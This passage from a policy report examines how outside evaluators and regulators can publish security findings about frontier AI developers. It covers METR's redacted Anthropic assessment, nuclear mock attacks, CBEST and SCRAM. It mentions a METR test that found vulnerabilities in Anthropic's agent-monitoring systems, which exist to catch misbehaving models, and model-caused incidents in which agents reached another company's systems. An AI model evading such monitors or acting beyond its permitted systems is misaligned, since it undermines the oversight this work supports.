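METR's most prominent work under the new arrangements is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about security, but it shows how much of the evidence in an evaluator's draft can be missing from the public version.

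Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected but could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

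METR then submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information. METR was able to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

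Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers can check part of this against an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR's main analysis of the index found that Anthropic's scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider who distrusted METR could therefore make a rough estimate, but could not weigh the evidence that persuaded METR most. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

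The assessment also let readers compare one of Anthropic's public claims with its private estimate. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was arguably true, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close the estimate was to 2.

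On 27 November the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full text. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

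The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Sharing it in confidence would largely meet Anthropic's stated objection, because a rival could benefit only if somebody leaked the document. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, but it had already trusted METR with the same material.

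An American committee would have more power over an American company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of the redacted report. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

### A security finding under the same rules

Suppose METR had instead overseen the fictional test described earlier, in which testers with an engineer's account reached the system that grants access to the weights on day 31, and staff noticed them on day 38. Everything in that result is non-public, so the company could redact all of it. The reason Anthropic gave in November would justify very little of this, because a rival cannot train a better model by learning that somebody took a week to notice an intruder. The company would more likely argue that the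 details could help attackers. That is a good reason to remove the route until the company closes it, but a poor reason to remove the dates. Readers might end up with something like this:

> We do not think the company's protections would stop most criminal groups. This conclusion depends heavily on a test whose details the company has redacted.

This would still be very useful, because a customer would know that a named evaluator had seen serious evidence of weakness and could ask the company about it. The evaluator's right to say that something important was redacted also gives the company a reason to avoid such redactions, since readers may suspect that the hidden evidence is even worse.

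The same redactions would weaken a favourable conclusion more. Readers of METR's November report could compare its answer with benchmark scores, but if the company had removed the evidence for "We think the weights are well protected", they would have nothing to compare it with and would have to trust the evaluator's skill as well as its honesty. It would help if a second evaluator saw the same records and reached the same conclusion. OpenAI has four assessors, but if each has a different scope, they may never check each other's work.

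Companies with redaction rights do not always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Unlike the number of intruders a company has caught, data on how quickly its research is advancing, and why, are close to its most valuable secrets.

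A delay can also make a finding less useful. If the delay has no limit, readers may not learn how badly a company protected a model until the company has replaced that model.

The company can also avoid the need for redactions by keeping security out of the scope, because even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish can report only on what the company let it examine. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, their agreement covered seven questions and left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

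### Tests of defences against theft

METR did not try to copy a model's weights in any of the assessments described above. The closest published example is a test of some of Anthropic's internal security and agent-monitoring systems. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking them and found several new vulnerabilities.

This test is outcome evidence from an outsider. The METR tester, one skilled person working for three weeks, also resembles RAND's SL2 attacker, but may have started with far more knowledge of the systems than a criminal would have. The vulnerabilities do not show that anyone could have stolen the weights. Systems that monitor agents exist mainly to catch a misbehaving model, so the test is probably better evidence about model-caused incidents than about theft.

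Developers pay security firms to attack their networks, as OpenAI does with SpecterOps, but these firms normally report to the company. A developer may also have asked an outside evaluator to attempt a theft under a contract that keeps the exercise secret. The lack of a well-known result therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models". This general definition does not obviously include an attempt to steal the weights, which would test the company's network, buildings and staff rather than a model.

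A realistic attempt would also need many more people. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. RAND's SL3 attacker has ten experienced professionals working for several months. Even three months would come to about 130 person-weeks, nearly five times as much. METR's staff are mostly experts on AI models, so they would probably need help from a security firm. Brundage and colleagues expect this and suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when they lack the skills.

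METR could still play an important part while the security firm, which has the necessary skill, carries out the attack. METR could agree on the rules with the firm, watch the attempt and publish a conclusion that the company could not veto.

### Government reviewers and compulsory audits

A government reviewer can have knowledge that METR lacks, such as intelligence about which foreign services are trying to break in. Companies may also be more willing to show their secrets to officials than to an organisation that works with their rivals. In her letter to the committee, White mentions Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models.

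Some results of government testing become public. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, had found two flaws in ChatGPT's agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This was a useful test of a product's security, but it did not test whether anyone could steal the model.

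When a government publishes neither the framework for its reviews nor their results, outsiders learn even less than they did from METR's redacted report. They cannot tell whether the reviewers examined protection against theft, what kind of attacker they considered or whether the developer passed. If a developer says "The government has reviewed our model", officials could have spent months trying to steal the weights or an afternoon asking the model about viruses. It may be essential to keep a particular weakness secret, but publishing the questions reviewers ask every developer would usually help attackers little.

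Outside review is still largely voluntary in the United States. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and some bills in Congress would require audits. But from 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so.

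Compulsory audits would fix one weakness of the current arrangements, because a developer could not end them after an unwelcome finding. How much they reveal about security will depend on what the auditors test. If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will have almost nothing to test where its promises are vague. They could check a precise rule, such as OpenAI's on who approves access to unreleased weights, against the access logs. Until 2028, developers can still decide how many such rules to put in their frameworks.

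## How other industries publish results without the details

A developer can publish some information about an attack without publishing everything. American nuclear regulators, British financial regulators and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have each found a way to release results while keeping the details private.

| Arrangement | Who holds the raw results | Who can punish a failure | What an outsider learns |
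|---|---|---|---|
| Mock attacks on American nuclear plants | The plant and its regulator; Congress gets a confidential version | The regulator, which can fine a plant or shut it down | How many mock attacks succeeded each year |
| CBEST tests of British financial firms | The firm, its testers and the regulators | The regulators, through their general powers over the firm | Which weaknesses are common |
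| MIT's SCRAM project | Each company holds only its own | Nobody | Which security failures cost the group most |

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses America's commercial reactors, has tested the plants' guards with mock attacks since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It tests each plant every three years.

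NRC inspectors first tour the plant and talk through possible attacks using a model of the site. They then write a scenario aimed at the plant's likely weak points, with help from active-duty special forces. A few weeks later, a mock attack force tries to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or its spent fuel. Both sides use laser gear in place of live weapons, while a separate team of guards protects the plant. The plant's operator sees the scenario beforehand and can object to parts it finds unrealistic, so the exercise does not test whether the plant would cope with a surprise attack.

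The exercise is effective if the guards protect the target set, ineffective if the attackers destroy all of it, and marginal if they destroy only part. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, including those from one fuel facility. Of 33 exercises, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding stopped three more. The public version does not name the sites where the attackers won or explain how they succeeded.

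These few numbers are informative because the NRC sets the type of attacker, defines success in advance and counts every exercise, including the cancelled ones. NRC staff write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a plant's security plans, even after two decades of improvement.

The NRC's severity ratings are much less informative. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, and all eight led to a "Green" finding, which means very low security significance. The plants may have fixed the problems quickly, but a reader who saw only the colour would not know that the attackers had "destroyed" a complete target set. A developer that published only severity ratings could mislead its customers in the same way.

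Changes in how thoroughly inspectors check can also distort the figures. The NRC's security inspections of all kinds produced 64 findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024. The NRC carried out fewer inspections, but findings per inspection also fell, from about 0.7 to 0.4. In June 2025, the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant performed badly. Security may also have improved, but readers can't tell from the totals by how much.

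Published inspection results are more useful when broken down by subject. At power plants, 26 cybersecurity inspections produced 41 findings, while 259 inspections of all other subjects produced 20. Readers can see from these totals that plants struggle most with cybersecurity, but an attacker learns almost nothing about how to get into a particular plant.

The yearly count may not continue in its current form. In April 2026, the Commission gave plants a larger role in writing the scenarios and agreed to describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses (NRC, *Staff Requirements*). Its staff had proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" because they encouraged a win-or-lose mentality, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. After 2028, plants will run the exercises while the NRC watches.

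In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), nuclear safety expert Edwin Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison is probably too harsh, since inspectors will still be there and the nuclear industry already manages the mock attack forces under NRC supervision. But Lyman is right about the conflict of interest, because a plant that writes its own scenario can steer the attackers away from its weakest point, and the public would see only that the guards won.

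### Attacks on British financial firms

CBEST, which the Bank of England and its fellow regulators have run since 2014, covers banks, insurers and the companies that operate financial markets. The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, describes the process. A regulator asks a firm to take a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, or the firm volunteers. The firm hires two accredited companies. One works out who would plausibly attack the firm and how, and the other carries out those attacks on the firm's live systems.

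Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the test also shows whether the defenders notice the attack. The firm normally gives the regulator the unredacted results, and the regulator supervises the repairs. The guide sets no penalty for a bad result, which is sensible because a firm that expected a fine for every successful attack would have good reason to hire weak testers. The regulators also press firms to change testers between assessments.

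Once a year the regulators publish what went wrong without naming anyone. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments in which testers imitated criminal groups, malicious insiders and highly capable states. It groups the weaknesses into five areas. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, some helpdesks barely checked who was calling, and some monitoring failed to spot data leaving the network.

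The Bank of England's published account of security tests is useful to a security team at another bank, which can check its own helpdesk, but much less useful to a customer. The Bank reports 469 "successful tactics", an average of 36 per assessment, but not how many tactics the testers tried, how many of the 13 attacks reached their goal, or how long the defenders took to notice. The Bank's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* drew on over 350 findings from tests of 14 firms. A finding is not the same as a tactic, so comparing the two totals cannot show whether security got better or worse.

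The 2025 publication also shows why outcome evidence is worth collecting. The firms rated their own threat intelligence (their ability to learn about likely attackers), and on average they beat their targets in every category. Testers then got into firms' systems using passwords stored in plain text. These results don't contradict each other, because knowing about attackers is different from stopping them, but anyone who saw only the self-assessments would have overestimated the firms' security.

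### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

The NRC and the Bank of England see the raw results. SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) is for companies that don't trust anyone else with their raw results. It computes totals from their records without letting anybody read them.

Secret shares are a simple way to do this. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 1 and 7 intrusions last year and want to reveal only the total. Each splits its number into three shares that add up to it, ignoring the hundreds. A picks 61 and 80 at random, so its third share must be 63, because 61 + 80 + 63 = 204, which leaves 4.

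| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 61 | 80 | 63 | 4 |
| B's shares | 15 | 47 | 39 | 1 |
| C's shares | 92 | 30 | 85 | 7 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 68 | 57 | 87 | 12 |

Each developer keeps one of its shares and privately sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the three shares it holds and publishes the sum. The published sums are 68, 57 and 87, which add up to 212, so the total is 12. (The method works as long as the true total is below 100.)

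A has seen only one of B's shares, 15, and cannot work out B's number from it because B chose that share at random. A can subtract its own 4 from the total and learn that B and C had 8 intrusions between them, but not how many each had. If A and C pool what they know, however, they can work out that B had 1.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed a similar method for banks in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*. They acknowledge that it cannot stop a participant from entering a false number. They think companies would have little reason to lie once their privacy was certain, but still want random inspections and severe penalties. The inspections would be essential for AI developers, because a developer might enter zero if it had missed an intrusion or did not want a record of one that a court could later demand.

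*SCRAM*, by de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), introduced a system of the same name that lets a central server add up encrypted numbers it cannot read. Every participant must then use its own key to unlock the answer, as Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains. A company can therefore refuse to unlock anything except the agreed total.

In the first trial, seven large companies contributed data on 50 incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malicious software, failing to block unauthorised network ports (the numbered channels programs use to communicate), and managing activity logs badly. All seven companies had said they blocked unauthorised ports, so an auditor using a checklist might have passed them all,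 even though the pooled losses showed that the control often failed.

The secrecy also made mistakes harder to catch. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), a paper on a rival system, reports that one company had entered its data in the wrong format. It also describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add, but says the trial showed the idea could work.

The MIT team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, enough to estimate the cost of a particular defence failing. It later collected data from 84 participants in a project on American municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, a lecture by Weitzner (2024), gives the example of a municipality with average security, which had a 1.6% chance of an incident each year and an average loss of $157,688 per incident, or an expected loss of about $2,500 a year. A town could use that figure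 to decide how much to spend on protection or insurance.

### Five developers are too few to hide among

The same method would work badly for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because the published total can reveal information about a single company even when each company's numbers are encrypted. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty showed mathematically that SCRAM's published totals could reveal sensitive information about individual participants.

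Suppose the five developers jointly report that somebody stole one company's model weights last year. Customers will ask each developer whether it was the victim. The four that were not have good reason to say so, and the fifth's silence then identifies it. Publishing the total losses for each category of incident can be just as revealing, because if a category contains only one incident, the total is that incident's cost. California's anonymised yearly reports under SB 53 will have the same problem.

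Statisticians usually protect people by adding random noise. In one classic method, each participant privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Did anyone steal your weights?" If the coin lands heads, the participant answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the participant flips again and answers yes for heads or no for tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that a company's weights were stolen, but an analyst who knows the odds can still estimate how many participants' true answer is yes. With 500 hospitals, the estimate would typically be off by about 19, or 4% of the group. With five developers, it would typically be off by about two, which would make the estimate useless.

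Magrefty adapted this method for small groups and also tried reporting clusters of similar values instead of exact ones. *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022), another MIT thesis, developed a different kind of protection for simple counts with few contributors. These methods might let five developers publish something like "three had few intrusions and two had many". A government could learn from that roughly how bad the problem was, but a customer choosing between the five would not learn which ones had few intrusions.

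For frontier developers, it would be better to name the company and withhold the technical details. Publishing a count under a company's name exposes it to lawsuits and lost sales, and could help a spy choose a target. But with only five companies, an anonymous count offers little protection against these risks, and it leaves out the information customers most need.

### Who would carry out the attacks

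The NRC and the Bank of England can require a test and see its results. No regulator commissions comparable attempts to steal a frontier developer's weights. A developer could volunteer for such a test, as British firms can, and have an embedded evaluator watch, but the evaluator would lack a regulator's authority to supervise repairs.

The tests would also have to be more frequent. A reactor's fences and guard posts can stay much the same for three years, but in that time a frontier developer may replace its best model several times and move the weights to new data centres.

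In a mock attack on a power plant, everyone can also see whether the attackers reached the equipment. But thieves can copy weights without anybody noticing, and no company would want testers to take the real ones. The developer could instead store a worthless file of the same size behind the same protections and have the testers try to copy it out. Like the laser gear at a nuclear plant, the decoy would make the attack fairly realistic without the damage.

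State attackers are the hardest to imitate in a test. American rules do not require nuclear plants to protect against attacks by foreign governments, so even a perfect NRC record is little evidence that a plant could withstand one. CBEST testers do imitate states, but a firm with a commercial budget can match a state's known techniques more easily than its resources. A yearly test could realistically provide good evidence about security against criminal groups and some about insiders, but only weak evidence about the most capable states.

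### What a yearly statement could contain

Arnold and Llerena have proposed periodic incident reports, and OpenAI has promised to summarise its security audits. Both overlap with this idea, but neither goes as far as publishing a yearly count of attempted thefts under each company's name.

Such counts would also help researchers who estimate risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on how often rare but costly cyber incidents happen, partly because many organisations do not share their breach records.

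A statement from a fictional developer might contain the following:

| Subject | Entry for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Attempts to copy a decoy file | Four planned and one cancelled; one of the other three succeeded |
| Attacker imitated | Ten professionals with three months and an ordinary engineer's account |
| Detection | Staff noticed the failed attempts after 2 and 11 days, and missed the successful one |
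| Real intrusions | Six confirmed, two of them after a warning from outside; one reached research code, none is known to have reached weights |
| Model-caused incidents | 40 in 3 million test runs; two reached another company's systems |
| Weaknesses found | Nine in access, six in monitoring, three in network separation; 16 fixed and retested |
| Coverage | Every system known to hold weights, except at one cloud supplier that refused to take part |
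| Outside check | A named evaluator saw the full records and could publish disagreements |

The entry on cancelled tests follows the NRC's example and makes it harder for a developer to cancel a test that is going badly without disclosing it. The list of weaknesses is about as detailed as the Bank of England's. Neither would help a thief much, especially if the developer delayed publishing the statement by a year.

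The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, a report on cybersecurity in general, proposes using harm, such as financial losses and physical damage, as the main measure. This works well for ransomware, where the victim soon knows what it has lost, but less well for stolen weights, because the harm may come much later. The fictional statement therefore counts what intruders reached, whether or not it has led to harm yet.

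Customers could compare such statements fairly only if the five developers first agreed, or a government decided, what attacker to test against, how much time to allow and what counts as success. Otherwise the developer in this example might look worse than one that had chosen an easier test to pass.
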